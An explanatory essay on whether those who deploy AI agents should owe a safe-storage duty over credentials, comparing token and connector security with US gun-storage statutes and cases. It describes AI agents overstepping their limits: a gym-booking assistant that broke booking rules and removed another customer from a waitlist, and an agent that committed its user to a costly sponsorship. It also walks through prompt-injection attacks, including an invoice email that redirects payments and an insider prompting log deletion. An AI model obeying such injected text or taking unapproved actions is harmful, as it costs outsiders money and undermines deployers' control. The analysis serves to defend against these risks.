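# Safe-storage duties for AI agent credentials, permissions and tool access

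## How AI agents hold credentials and permissions, and how these are misused

An AI agent is an AI model joined to software that lets it use tools to take actions such as sending email, running code or making payments. To act on a real system, it needs credentials, which are secrets such as passwords, keys and tokens that prove a right of access. The deployer, the organisation or person that puts the agent to work, decides which credentials it gets. If a fraudster takes control of the agent, or the agent goes beyond its task, people who had no part in that decision can bear the loss.

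Some laws require gun owners to lock up their firearms because a child or thief might otherwise get them. People disagree about whether deployers owe outsiders a similar safe-storage duty over the credentials, permissions and tools they give to AI agents, and about which security measures that duty would require before an agent gets access to real systems. Much of the disagreement depends on how agents reach other systems.

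### One payment, step by step

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as AI models that use computer systems on people's behalf by calling tools in a loop. A tool is a function that software can run on request, such as "search the mailbox". The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), from six cyber security agencies in five countries, adds that organisations intend these systems to run without continuous human intervention, often towards goals that nobody has fully specified.

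Suppose a small firm sets up an agent to handle its bills. The agent reads a shared mailbox where invoices arrive, looks up each supplier in the firm's records, and pays through a connection to the firm's bank. Call it the invoice agent. The steps of a single payment follow Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the AI company's guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, except that the guide leaves out the credential:

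1. The firm's software sends the model its instructions, the text of an invoice, and a list of the available tools with the details each one needs.
2. The model returns a structured request, for example to use the payment tool with a certain payee, account number and amount. Nothing has yet happened outside the conversation.
3. The firm's software reads the request, attaches the firm's bank credential and sends both to the bank.
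4. The bank's system checks that the credential is valid and covers payments. If it does, the money moves.
5. The software passes the bank's confirmation back to the model, which either requests another tool or finishes.

So the model cannot pay anyone by itself. Between steps 2 and 3, ordinary software could compare the request with a rule and refuse it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, treats this as the most important moment for security. In its account, a model's choice to call a tool is only a proposal, and the surrounding system still has to decide whether to allow it. The review finds that many systems include broad statements of intent ("ask before sending") but nothing that reliably intercepts the final operation and checks it against the task.

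Anthropic runs the code for some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the deployer only switches those tools on.

### Keys, tokens and standing access

The crudest credential in common use is the static API key, a long secret string that one program presents when it contacts another. Anyone who has the string can use it, and Surapani and colleagues point out that the receiving service cannot tell the intended agent from a compromised one. These keys tend to cover a whole account, and they keep working until someone cancels them.

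Access tokens were meant to improve on shared secrets of this kind. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) sets out the standard behind many of the screens that ask a user to let one app into another. Before OAuth, a user who wanted a printing service to fetch photos from a photo site had to give the service a password. The service had to store the password, could reach everything in the account, and kept that access until the user changed the password, which also cut off every other service using it. Under OAuth, the user approves the request with a server that the photo site trusts, and that server issues the printing service a token. The token's scope defines which actions and data it allows, and its lifetime determines when it stops working.

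The expiry of an access token does not always end an agent's access, because the same standard provides for refresh tokens, which a program can exchange for a new access token when the old one runs out. An agent with a one-hour access token and a refresh token that lasts for months has access for months. Security engineers call this standing access because it stays valid whether or not a task needs it. The invoice agent may have work to do on only one afternoon a week, but its bank connection stays open all week.

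A scope such as "send email" does not specify who may receive the email or what it is for. Similarly, a scope that lets the invoice agent create payments will usually not specify the supplier, invoice or amount. The long-standing remedy in computer security is least privilege, which means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. This is hard to apply to agents because the task often does not exist until somebody types it. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells a browser agent to post a comment on issue 745 of a software project saying that the work is finished. The right permission would cover only that page and its comment box. If the user next asks for a summary of the issue, the right permission changes. Deployers who cannot predict these requests are tempted to grant broad access at the start.

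An agent's access also grows after its owner first approves it. Surapani and colleagues describe an agent whose owner approved it to read a calendar, and which later gains access to email, files or payments as people connect more tools. The agent's own code hasn't changed, so a firm that reviews only code changes would miss the added access.

### Connectors

Agents increasingly reach their tools through connectors with a common design. The best known is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic created. Its documentation compares it to a USB-C port, which connects many devices with one kind of plug. A program called an MCP server presents the functions of a mailbox, database or bank interface to the agent as tools. Some servers run on the internet and others on the user's own machine. One study that Surapani and colleagues cite counted 177,436 agent tools in public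 MCP repositories, all created between November 2024 and February 2026, and found that a rising share of them take actions.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) specifies how a remote server should check credentials. The agent's software attaches a token to every request. The server must confirm that the token was meant for it and reject expired tokens. If a valid token lacks the scope an operation requires, the server should refuse the request and name that scope. The agent's software can then ask for a new token covering the old scopes plus the missing ones, so permissions accumulate unless someone reduces them.

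All of this is optional, so an operator can run an MCP server that checks no credentials and still comply with the protocol. The previous version, Model Context Protocol (2025), had the same rule. Servers on the user's own machine normally take their credentials from the machine's settings instead. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that such servers may have direct access to the user's system. An agent that can also run commands there may be able to read the stored secrets, in which case the credentials are no longer kept separate from the model.

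### How one email redirects a payment

An email that appears to come from a regular supplier reaches the shared mailbox with an invoice attached. It says the supplier has changed banks and asks the firm to update its record and pay all open invoices to the new account today. A cruder version hides the text from human readers and addresses it to AI systems. The invoice agent reads the message as part of its job, and the model requests a change to the supplier's record and then a payment. The firm's software attaches the bank credential, and the bank pays the thief.

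Prompt injection means placing hostile instructions in text that an agent reads. Fraudsters used the same trick on human clerks long before agents existed. But a model receives a firm's instructions and a stranger's email as one body of text, and it has no reliable way to tell whose words carry authority.

Telling the agent to ignore all instructions in emails would not work either. An invoice may contain instructions the firm wants the agent to follow, such as "pay within 14 days and quote reference 3312". Christodorescu and colleagues argue more generally that agents must take new directions from what they read, including tool manuals, and that harmless directions differ from harmful ones in where the text came from and how far it changes the task. They also stress that a model's refusals are probabilistic. If a safeguard blocks 99 per cent of unauthorised requests, an attacker can look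 for the one per cent that get through.

In this example, the firm loses its own money and the supplier waits to be paid. If the mailbox credential allows sending as well as reading, the same email could also lead the agent to write to the firm's customers from the firm's genuine address and give them the thief's account number for their next payment.

Computer scientists call the underlying fault the confused deputy problem. Someone without authority tricks a program that has it into using it for them. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy told what he called a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers using Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, could name a file where it should write its debugging notes. The compiler also collected usage statistics, so the company gave it permission to write in the system directory that held the statistics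 file. The same directory held the customers' billing records. When a customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging notes, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had permission to write there, and the notes overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the customer and the company but had no way to mark which authority it was using for which file. He also insisted that the code was correct when Tymshare's programmers wrote it. It became wrong when the company widened the compiler's permissions, and someone would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file to notice. An agent's deployer faces much the same problem each time it adds a tool.

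Surapani and colleagues describe a case similar to that of the invoice agent. A user asks only for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, but one message there asks for a payment. The main agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without passing on the read-only limit, and the finance agent uses its valid credential to make the payment. The payment service can identify the caller but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

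The term "confused deputy" also has narrower uses. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses it for the case where an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries and gets them because the agent is allowed to open the personnel database and the employee is not. The MCP security guidance applies it to a particular flaw in how some servers obtain a user's consent. Hardy's broader sense is more useful for questions of liability because it covers any outsider who uses an agent's authority.

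### Theft, hijacking and uninstructed action

The invoice agent can do harm in three quite different ways, and the comparison with guns does not fit them equally well.

An attacker may steal the credential. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines this as taking a token from an agent or tool and replaying it from somewhere else. The agent plays no further part. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies trace the danger to organisations' familiar habits of keeping keys unchanged for long periods, sharing one key among several agents, or storing keys carelessly. Of the three failures, this is the closest to the theft of an unlocked gun, and the precautions are similar in that they concern where the secret is kept, who can get at it and how soon it stops working.

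In a hijacking, an outsider takes control of the agent's actions, as in the story of the email, and the credential never leaves the firm's systems. A perfect vault for the bank token would have made no difference, because the agent must be able to use the token to do its job, and an attacker who controls the agent can use it too. The damage depends on what the credential allows and on any checks the model's request must pass before it reaches the bank. In one scenario from the six agencies, an attacker compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, inherits the agent's wide access to financial systems, and alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because every entry records a trusted agent using its own permissions, and the firm is slow to notice.

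The hijacker may also be an insider. The agencies describe an employee outside the privileged IT group who asks an update agent to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

An uninstructed action is a significant step beyond the task that nobody, whether operator or attacker, told the agent to take. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to an ABC News report about an AI assistant that a user had asked to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system without approval to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. Only a place in a gym class was at stake, but the person who lost out had no part in the arrangement. An invoice agent told to clear the backlog by Friday might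 also pursue its user's goal by unapproved means, such as paying a bill that the firm disputes or editing a supplier's record so that a mismatched invoice goes through.

Credential theft, the hijacking of an agent and an action the agent takes without instruction can look identical to a bank, because in each case it receives a valid credential with a request inside its scope. A court would see large differences, because theft and hijacking involve a criminal who is to blame, even if nobody ever finds them. If the agent took an action nobody told it to take, the only people who could be blamed are those who built it, set it up or gave it instructions.

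### What a victim would have to prove

A customer who paid the thief after an email from the hijacked invoice agent would probably have no contract that covers the loss. In common-law countries the usual claim would be negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care that was owed to the victim. It has four elements:

- **Duty:** the firm owed this customer a legal duty to take reasonable care.
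- **Breach:** the firm took less care than a reasonable firm in its position would have taken.
- **Causation:** the harm would not have happened without the breach, and the link between the two is close enough for the law to hold the firm responsible.
- **Damage:** the customer suffered a kind of harm that the law compensates.

The firm could dispute each of these. It may say that it owed no duty to people who merely received its emails, that small firms everywhere connect agents to their mailboxes this way, or that the thief caused the loss. A statutory safe-storage duty could settle much of the dispute over duty and breach in advance by specifying who must secure an agent's access and how. The customer would still have to show that the missing precaution would have stopped this particular email.

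## What the law requires of people who store guns

A safe-storage statute requires people to secure a firearm when they are not carrying it or keeping it under their control. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 131L*, in the text published in June 2026, prohibits anyone from keeping a firearm anywhere unless it is in a locked container or fitted with a tamper-resistant lock. The lock must be engaged and must prevent anyone except the owner or another lawful user from firing the gun.

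An owner commits the offence by leaving the gun unlocked, even if nobody ever touches it. For an ordinary firearm, the penalty is a fine of $1,000 to $7,500, up to a year and a half in prison, or both. If a person under 18 who has no firearm identification card could have reached the gun without "an unforeseeable trespass", the fine starts at $2,500 and the maximum prison term is 12 years, or 15 for large-capacity weapons.

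### Child-access laws and laws for every owner

Some states require safe storage only where a child might get the gun. New Hampshire restricts storage around children up to the age of 16, according to a footnote in the First Circuit's *Jones v. Secord* (2012), a federal appeal about a stolen revolver. Under such a law, an owner has to predict who will come into the house, and a court may have to reassess that prediction years later, whereas a Massachusetts owner only has to check the lock.

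Connecticut has moved from one model to the other, according to *Child Access Prevention in Connecticut*, a guide from the gun-control organisation Giffords. Until October 2019 the state's rule covered only loaded guns and set the age limit for children at 16. Ethan's Law (Connecticut General Assembly, *Public Act No. 19-5*, 2019) extended the rule to unloaded guns and raised the age limit to 18. It kept an existing provision covering homes where a resident could not legally possess a gun or posed a risk of imminent injury to anyone. In 2023 the legislature removed the age limit.

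Connecticut's current rule, which appears in FindLaw's *Responsibilities re storage of firearms*, covers anyone who keeps a firearm on premises under their control. It is looser than the Massachusetts rule in that the owner may store the gun either in a securely locked container or "in a manner which a reasonable person would believe to be secure". An owner who hid an unlocked pistol behind a panel could argue in Connecticut that it was stored securely, but could not make that argument in Massachusetts.

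### What a breach proves in a civil claim

Fines and prison terms do not compensate the person who was shot, so the effect of a storage violation in a lawsuit matters more to that person. A legislature can make the owner strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness, as Connecticut did. Or it can adopt negligence per se, as Oregon did, under which breaking a safety statute can itself count as failing to take reasonable care. The two rules differ less in practice than their names suggest.

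Under section 52-571g of the Connecticut General Statutes, a gun owner or other person who breaks the storage rule is "strictly liable for damages" if a person on the section's list obtains the gun and then injures or kills someone. The list covers anyone under 18 and any resident of the premises who is legally ineligible to have a gun or who poses a risk of imminent injury. The legislature widened the storage duty in 2023 but not this list. The list leaves out adult burglars from outside the household, so the victim of such a burglar cannot claim under the section even if the owner broke the storage rule. The liability is also less strict than it sounds, because an owner has not broken the rule if a reasonable person would have thought the storage secure.

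Section 166.395 of the Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 166* requires owners to secure guns with an engaged trigger or cable lock, in a locked container or in a locked gun room. A lock does not count if its key or combination is "readily available" to someone the owner has not authorised. If a person obtains a gun because of a breach and uses it within two years to injure a person or property, the breach is negligence per se, and the owner cannot use acting reasonably as a defence. As introduced in 2021, the bill would have imposed strict liability, according to a summary from the Oregon Legislature. The final wording does not use that term, but it rules out the defence that would usually distinguish negligence from strict liability. A victim still has to prove that the breach let someone get the gun.

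Oregon's negligence rule also has a burglary exception, which applies if the person got the gun by entering or remaining unlawfully in a dwelling. But a separate section requires owners to report a lost or stolen gun, normally within 72 hours of when they knew or should have known it was gone. An owner who fails to do so is negligent per se if someone is later hurt with the gun, for up to two years or until the report is made. This section has no burglary exception, so an owner whose pistol is stolen from an unlocked drawer by a burglar may avoid liability under the storage section but still be liable for a later injury if they don't report the theft in time.

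Massachusetts law gives victims less help in civil cases. A breach of section 131L is "evidence of wanton or reckless conduct," which a jury can weigh against other evidence. This rule applies only if someone under 18 got the gun, and not if that person was a trespasser nobody could have foreseen. If an adult took the gun, the victim has to rely on the common law of negligence, as the family of a Massachusetts police officer did.

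### The gun cabinet in Sharon Kask's basement

On the night of 10 May 1999, Officer Lawrence Jupin and his partner saw a man in military camouflage walking along a country road. They found a hunting knife on him and began to check for warrants. The man, Jason Rivers, had missed a probation hearing that month. He ran, and during the chase he shot Jupin three times with a .357 magnum handgun. Jupin died of his wounds.

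The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Jupin v. Kask* (2006) concerns the house where Jason got the gun. Sharon Kask owned it and lived there with Jason's father, Willis Rivers, a licensed hunter who kept about thirty firearms in a padlocked particle-board cabinet he had built in the basement. The screws of the metal hasp were exposed, so anyone with a screwdriver could remove it without touching the lock. Jason no longer lived there but had a key to the house and came and went freely, though he had no permission to take a gun. He removed the hasp, took the handgun and put the screws back, and his father at first told the police that nothing was missing.

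Kask knew that Jason had assaulted a college professor and spent ten days under psychiatric observation, had gone to prison for assaulting a former girlfriend, and had left the Army without permission. But she had nothing to do with the guns and preferred not to know where Rivers kept the cabinet key.

Jupin's mother sued Kask for negligence, and a trial judge dismissed the claim, ruling that Kask owed the officer no duty. The Supreme Judicial Court reversed. The judges accepted that people generally have no duty to protect others from a stranger's crimes, but they listed exceptions, such as a bar's duty to other drivers when it serves a drunk customer. They considered the risk here "both foreseeable and foreseen". Kask had testified that a stolen gun was dangerous in the wrong hands and that people who stored guns had a responsibility to prevent theft. It was enough for her to foresee that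 a violent man with free access to the house might take a gun and shoot someone, even if she did not foresee a foot chase or that the victim would be a police officer.

Besides foreseeability, the court considered whether a duty would be good policy. It reasoned that guns are so dangerous that even limited control over them can create a duty. The burden on Kask was light, since she only had to make sure that Jason could not get at the guns or have them removed. The duty would also apply to few people, because it depended on allowing long-term storage while a person known to be dangerous had regular access. It would not expose every host to lawsuits over what guests do.

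The judges also drew on section 131L, although it did not bind Kask, who neither owned the guns nor had authority to use them. They treated it as a sign of public concern about guns reaching unauthorised people. A storage statute can therefore support a negligence claim against someone it does not cover.

The court sent the case back for a jury to decide whether Kask had taken reasonable care, and remarked that a jury might well find the locked cabinet sufficient. It declined to decide whether an owner owes a duty when a burglar steals a badly stored gun. It cited a 2000 law review article by McClurg, who found that only a handful of courts had faced that question and that more had rejected liability than accepted it.

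Jupin's mother had two other theories, and both failed. She argued that anyone who keeps a dangerous thing for their own benefit should be strictly liable if it escapes. Massachusetts reserves that rule for unusual and extraordinary uses of property, and the judges held that keeping lawful, unloaded guns at home was "neither ultrahazardous nor extraordinary". They added that Jason's theft would have defeated the claim anyway, because an intervening crime by someone else is a defence to strict liability. In negligence the same theft did not defeat the duty, since theft was the very thing that reasonable care should have guarded against. (Connecticut had by then imposed strict liability for badly stored guns that children obtained, but its legislature did so, in 1999.)

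Public nuisance, the other theory, covers interference with the community's safety or health. Explosives stored in a city can be a nuisance because they may go off by themselves and kill people next door. Unloaded guns do not fire on their own, and AI agents may differ from them in this respect. The court attributed the harm to the theft and the shooting, not the storage, but left open whether far worse conduct with guns might be a nuisance.

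### The revolver under the water heater

Lawrence Secord kept a revolver in a cabin at his hunting camp in New Hampshire. He hid it under the base of the water-heater platform but did not lock it up, and the ammunition was in plain sight. The cabin was normally locked, but family members knew where to find a spare key. His grandson Michael Woodbury had hunted and fished there as a boy. In 1994 Woodbury offended his grandfather by cancelling a fishing trip and was no longer welcome at the camp. He later committed a series of felonies, including bank robbery and breaking and entering.

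In May 2007, after about ten years without contact, Woodbury turned up uninvited at Secord's home in Maine. Secord received him coldly, and Woodbury left within minutes. Some weeks later Woodbury broke into the cabin, found the revolver and killed three people during a robbery. The executrix of the estate of Gary Jones, one of the victims, sued Secord for leaving the gun unsecured and for failing to report its theft promptly. The reporting claim failed because no evidence showed that Secord knew the gun was missing before the killings.

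The storage claim failed because Secord owed no legal duty. New Hampshire's storage statute protected children, so the claim rested only on the common law. The common law generally doesn't require people to protect others from third parties' crimes, but it makes an exception when the defendant creates "an especial temptation and opportunity for criminal misconduct". The exception is not limited to weapons. New Hampshire's highest court had applied it to a private investigator who gave a client another person's details, because stalking and identity theft were foreseeable results. But the exception requires a very high degree of risk, and the First Circuit found no "particularized risk of harm" in Secord's case. Woodbury had not, as far as the evidence showed, been to the camp for about thirteen years, and Secord had no reason to think he was anywhere near it.

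The two cases came out differently because Kask knew of a particular dangerous person with current access to the place where the guns were, and Secord did not. Physical security does not explain the difference, since Kask's guns were in a padlocked cabinet and Secord's revolver was only hidden, which makes Secord look more careless. The Supreme Court of Indiana had relied on the same fact in *Estate of Heck v. Stoffer* (2003), where parents owed a duty to a police officer shot by their violent adult son, who had kept a key to their house.

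The cases do not clearly conflict, though. The federal judges were applying New Hampshire law and declined to follow *Jupin* because they had no authority to adopt another state's rule. Massachusetts judges might also have rejected the claim against Secord, since a break-in by an unwelcome relative is close to a burglary, and they had left open the question of burglaries.

### Handing over a gun and failing to lock it up

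If Kask had lent Jason the handgun, the natural claim against her would have been negligent entrustment. Section 390 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American common law, applies to a person who supplies an object for someone else to use. The supplier is liable if they know, or have reason to know, that the user is likely to handle it dangerously because of youth, inexperience or some other cause. This covers physical harm to the user and to anyone else the supplier should expect the use to endanger. Lending a car to a drunk driver is a standard example.

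In an entrustment claim, the plaintiff has to prove that the supplier let the user have the object and had reason to know that the user was unfit. Whether the object was locked up is irrelevant, because the supplier gave the user access to it. In a negligent storage claim, nobody gave the taker permission, and the fault is making the gun too easy to take. Storage statutes go further and generally do not require the victim to show that the owner knew anything about the taker. *Jupin* falls between these positions because Kask never entrusted Jason with a gun, but her duty still depended on what she knew about him, much as a lender's would.

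Legislatures have treated entrusting a gun to the wrong person separately from storing it carelessly. In Connecticut, a person who transfers a gun to someone they know is barred from having one is strictly liable for the resulting injuries, whoever fires it. In Oregon, a person who hands a gun to a minor must directly supervise its use, with some exceptions for hunting and target shooting, and failing to do so is negligence per se. A firm that gives an AI agent a bank credential does so deliberately, so entrustment may be the closer comparison until someone steals the credential.

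### Whether storage laws reduce deaths

The best evidence on storage laws concerns children and teenagers. Since 2018, RAND, an American research organisation, has published four editions of *The Science of Gun Policy*, a review of gun-law studies. The first edition covered more than 100 combinations of policies and outcomes and found that researchers had studied surprisingly few of them rigorously. Child-access laws were an exception, and the evidence already supported the conclusion that they reduce self-inflicted gun injuries among young people and accidental shootings of children.

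RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) rates this evidence "supportive", its highest rating. The fourth edition also links the laws to fewer firearm homicides among young people, according to the Concord Monitor's *Safe storage and minimum age gun laws would curb violence, study says*. The ratings measure how strong the evidence is, not how many deaths a law prevents.

*Changes in Firearm Mortality Following the Implementation of State Laws* (Schell, Cefalu and colleagues, 2020) used changes in state laws between 1970 and 2016 to estimate how firearm deaths among people of all ages changed after a law took effect. It associated child-access laws with a fall of about 6 per cent six years after adoption, with a 97 per cent probability that deaths fell. The United States had about 39,000 gun deaths a year at the time, so a 6 per cent fall would mean more than 2,300 fewer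 deaths a year. This figure only indicates the scale, because many states already had such laws.

In RAND's *Firearm Use and Storage Restrictions Associated with Reduction in Firearm Deaths* (2020), Schell also acknowledged that the estimates remain uncertain. Researchers could not assign laws to states at random, and a state that passes a storage law may be changing in other ways that affect gun deaths. The estimated effect was also similar in size for homicide and suicide, which is a little surprising for laws about children. Perhaps a gun locked away from a child is also harder to steal or for an adult to reach in a crisis, but the pattern would look much the same if something else in those states were reducing deaths.

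There is less evidence on theft by adults. The OHSU-PSU School of Public Health's *Protecting Children with Oregon's Secure Firearm Storage Law* (2026) reports that research has associated secure-storage laws with a lower risk of firearm theft, suicide and accidental shootings. But the 6 per cent estimate does not isolate killings of strangers with stolen guns, such as those of Jupin and Jones. Schell and colleagues also analysed child-access laws as a single class, so their result cannot show whether letting victims sue prevents more deaths than a fine does.

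## The case for a safe-storage duty on those who deploy agents

A safe-storage duty for AI agents could require that anyone who gives an agent access that could seriously harm outsiders first take reasonable steps to secure that access against theft, hijacking and uninstructed use. The duty would not cover agents that can only search the web or tidy their owner's calendar, or losses that fall on the deployer alone. A deployer who skipped these steps would break the rule on the day the agent got its credentials, much as a Massachusetts gun owner commits an offence by leaving a gun unlocked. A firm that took reasonable steps but was still breached by a new kind of attack would have complied.

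The invoice agent clearly falls under this rule if its mailbox credential lets it write to customers in the firm's name. If it could only spend the firm's own money, the case for applying the rule would be weaker, though suppliers might still go unpaid.

No legal scholar appears to have applied gun-storage law to those who deploy AI agents, so the argument has to be pieced together from separate sources. Security engineers already compare agents to guns. For example, a blog post by the security company Jetstream calls an agent "a loaded gun" if it has private data, reads untrusted text and can contact the outside world. The post warns engineers about this risk but makes no claim about who should pay for the harm.

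The nearest legal argument is in Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, which discusses the "negligent storage" of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. In one of his examples, an insider steals a badly protected model from its developer and uses it to kill many people. Product liability would not apply because the developer never sold or distributed the model, but negligence would. Courts sometimes excuse defendants from liability for other people's crimes, but Ramakrishnan finds that they often refuse to do so when a criminal has stolen something dangerous and the harm was highly foreseeable and especially severe. He cites a 2008 Florida decision that a holder of anthrax had a duty to guard against its theft and criminal use. He is writing about developers, though, and the theft of a small firm's bank token would probably do far less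 harm than the theft of anthrax.

### Who counts as a deployer

Several companies may have helped provide the invoice agent. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) describes a market in which some companies supply models, others build agents on them, and others provide the platforms that connect agents to outside services. The firm is the deployer because it, and none of these companies, chose to connect this mailbox to this bank account.

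It is less obvious who should bear the duty when more than one party decides what an agent can access. If an agent product demands full access to a mailbox and offers nothing narrower, its maker has made part of the decision and should carry part of the duty. A contractor who sets up the agent and picks its permissions is in a similar position. An employee who connects an agent to a work account is normally acting for the firm, which could have blocked the connection. When an agent passes work to other agents, the original deployer remains responsible for the results. Gabison and Xian would treat a bad choice of sub-agent as a likely failure of supervision by that deployer.

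### Why the duty would fall on the deployer

*Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of agents that act for users on online platforms, proposes assigning responsibility to whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The deployer controls the agent's permissions, so it is usually best placed to manage risks from the choice of credentials, their scope and the hours during which they work. But the paper assigns responsibility for actions outside an agent's scope to the company that provides the agent. Its principle therefore supports a duty over what the deployer connects, and does not make the deployer responsible for every weakness in the model.

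Deployers would also struggle to claim that they didn't know about the danger. Government cyber security agencies have published warnings, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an AI industry body, offers security guidance to deployers and users as well as developers. After an incident at Meta, Stack Overflow's *AI agents expose the security checks you never actually wrote* (2026) described the failure as an ordinary engineering gap. It recommended narrowing the credentials, verifying who is giving the order, adding a check before any irreversible action, and keeping records, all of which engineering teams already know how to do. A five-person firm with no engineers may not know how to do these things. But Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, expects negligence claims against users to become more relevant as the risks become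 common knowledge, because courts ask what an ordinary person would have foreseen.

The victims cannot protect themselves by contract. Gabison and Xian recommend that AI providers and their users divide possible liability by contract, but the customer who receives the hijacked agent's email is not a party to such a contract, cannot inspect the agent's permissions, and may not know that an agent wrote the message. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, contrasts a driver who chooses to use a self-driving car with a patient whose hospital uses AI without telling them, and the customer's position is much closer to the patient's.

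Finally, a rule fixed in advance would save courts from assessing each design from scratch. In an ordinary negligence claim, the customer might need an expert to explain why this combination of mailbox, model and bank connection was careless, and the expert could cost more than the customer lost. According to Lawfare, a website on law and security, proof that the firm had broken a safety statute would often settle or nearly settle that question. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* goes part of the way towards such a rule. It proposes that courts stop arguing over foreseeability when deciding whether a duty exists, and instead recognise duties for whole categories of case. They would still examine the facts when deciding breach and causation. The proposal covers only personal injury and is aimed at developers, but the method would work for deployers too.

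Under a safe-storage duty, a court would also not have to determine what the agent intended, because it would look only at what the deployer did before handing over access. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, warn that laws which depend on intention could let people escape liability by acting through AI programs, which do not have intentions as humans do. They recommend objective standards of conduct instead.

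How much legal dispute a safe-storage duty would prevent depends on its wording. Anyone can see whether a gun's trigger lock is engaged, but a rule requiring "reasonable steps" would establish that deployers have a duty while leaving much of the argument over whether they breached it. To settle more of that argument, a legislature or regulator would have to list the required steps and revise the list as attacks change.

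### Tying liability to control and authorisation

The most developed account of how liability could follow a deployer's choices is an interaction-based framework by Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*. It classifies each step of an incident by the relationship between the person's plan and what the system did:

- **Pure tool use:** the person controls every step, as with a calculator or a search engine. Ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings applies.
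- **Collaborative planning:** the person sets a goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the person acts on it. For an agent that chooses the means, Yao borrows from the law on independent contractors, under which a client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. For an agent that advises, the model is a professional's duty to check a consultant's advice.
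- **Autonomous drift:** the agent pursues an aim that nobody gave it. Yao compares this to an employee who abandons the job for purposes of their own, at which point the employer stops being liable. The user drops out, and the developer becomes strictly liable for a defective design.

To classify a harmful step, a court would check the agent's log to see whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects that goal to the step, and whether the step was within the permissions granted. It would also check whether the agent took a high-risk action, such as one that is irreversible or affects third parties, without asking for confirmation.

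Yao applies this to a case the New York Times reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. By the time he woke, it had agreed on his behalf to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (roughly $31,000). Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao treats the sponsorship as an unauthorised means to an authorised goal. Liability could fall on the developer, tool provider or deployer who let the agent make such commitments without capping its spending, narrowing its authority or requiring confirmation. A user who had knowingly given the agent unrestricted authority over payments could share the blame.

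This supports the proposed duty because granting excessive permissions can itself be the fault. It also gives courts something they can inspect. Under Yao's "Reasonable Agent" standard, which is addressed mainly to developers, the test is whether a system required confirmation before high-risk actions, showed its sources and uncertainty, checked as it worked that it was still pursuing the user's goals, and kept records that nobody could alter undetected. A judge can establish whether those features existed without deciding whether a model's output was reasonable.

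The framework is less helpful on hijacking, because none of Yao's four worked cases involves an outside attacker. Suppose a thief's email leads the invoice agent to pay a false account. The log would show an authorised goal, steps that look like bill-paying, a valid permission and no confirmation. An honest mistake by the agent would leave almost the same record. Yao also separates the user, who sets the task, from the developer or deployer, who builds what the agent can do, but the small firm is both user and deployer. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the framework against court decisions, and that people may come to approve every request out of habit.

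### How far the comparison with guns holds

A gun needs someone to fire it, but an agent can send an email or make a payment without being told to. Gun-storage laws therefore have no parallel to the part of the proposed duty that covers uninstructed action. Supporters can reply that an agent needs more precaution than a gun because it can cause harm without anyone taking it. They can also point out that California has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing, as a standalone defence, that the system acted autonomously.

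The philosopher Bruno Latour questioned whether guns are passive. In his view, holding a gun changes both the person and the gun, so that the two act together. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) applies this view to AI. Similarly, neither the invoice agent's model nor its bank credential can pay anyone alone, and the deployer puts them together. That is a good reason to give the deployer a duty, though one closer to entrustment than to storage.

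The timing of the danger also differs. Owners lock guns away when they are not using them, but an agent is most exposed while it is working, because it is then reading strangers' messages with live credentials. Gun owners do have responsibilities beyond storage, however. *Rethinking legal responsibility for stolen guns*, from the gun-control group Everytown Law, quotes the firearm industry's own trade association as telling owners to keep a gun under their control at all times and to lock it up when it is not. Both instructions can apply to agents. When the invoice agent is idle, the firm can switch off its bank access, which is close to locking a gun cabinet. While the agent is working, the firm would have to supervise it or limit what it can do. The comparison is weaker here, because people buy agents so that they do not have to watch them. Yao notes that a single permission prompt at setup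 does little once a long-running agent has begun to act.

A more serious difficulty is that guns wound and kill, whereas most agents with office credentials are more likely to lose money or expose information. Ramakrishnan explains that negligence law imposes a general duty not to carelessly cause physical harm, but recognises a duty to prevent purely economic or emotional harm only in narrow circumstances. If a developer's negligence led its AI sales agent to defraud a consumer, existing doctrine would give the consumer no negligence claim. He calls this a "remedial black hole" and proposes that courts extend developers' duties to conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it. His reasoning seems to apply to deployers too, but no court has to accept it.

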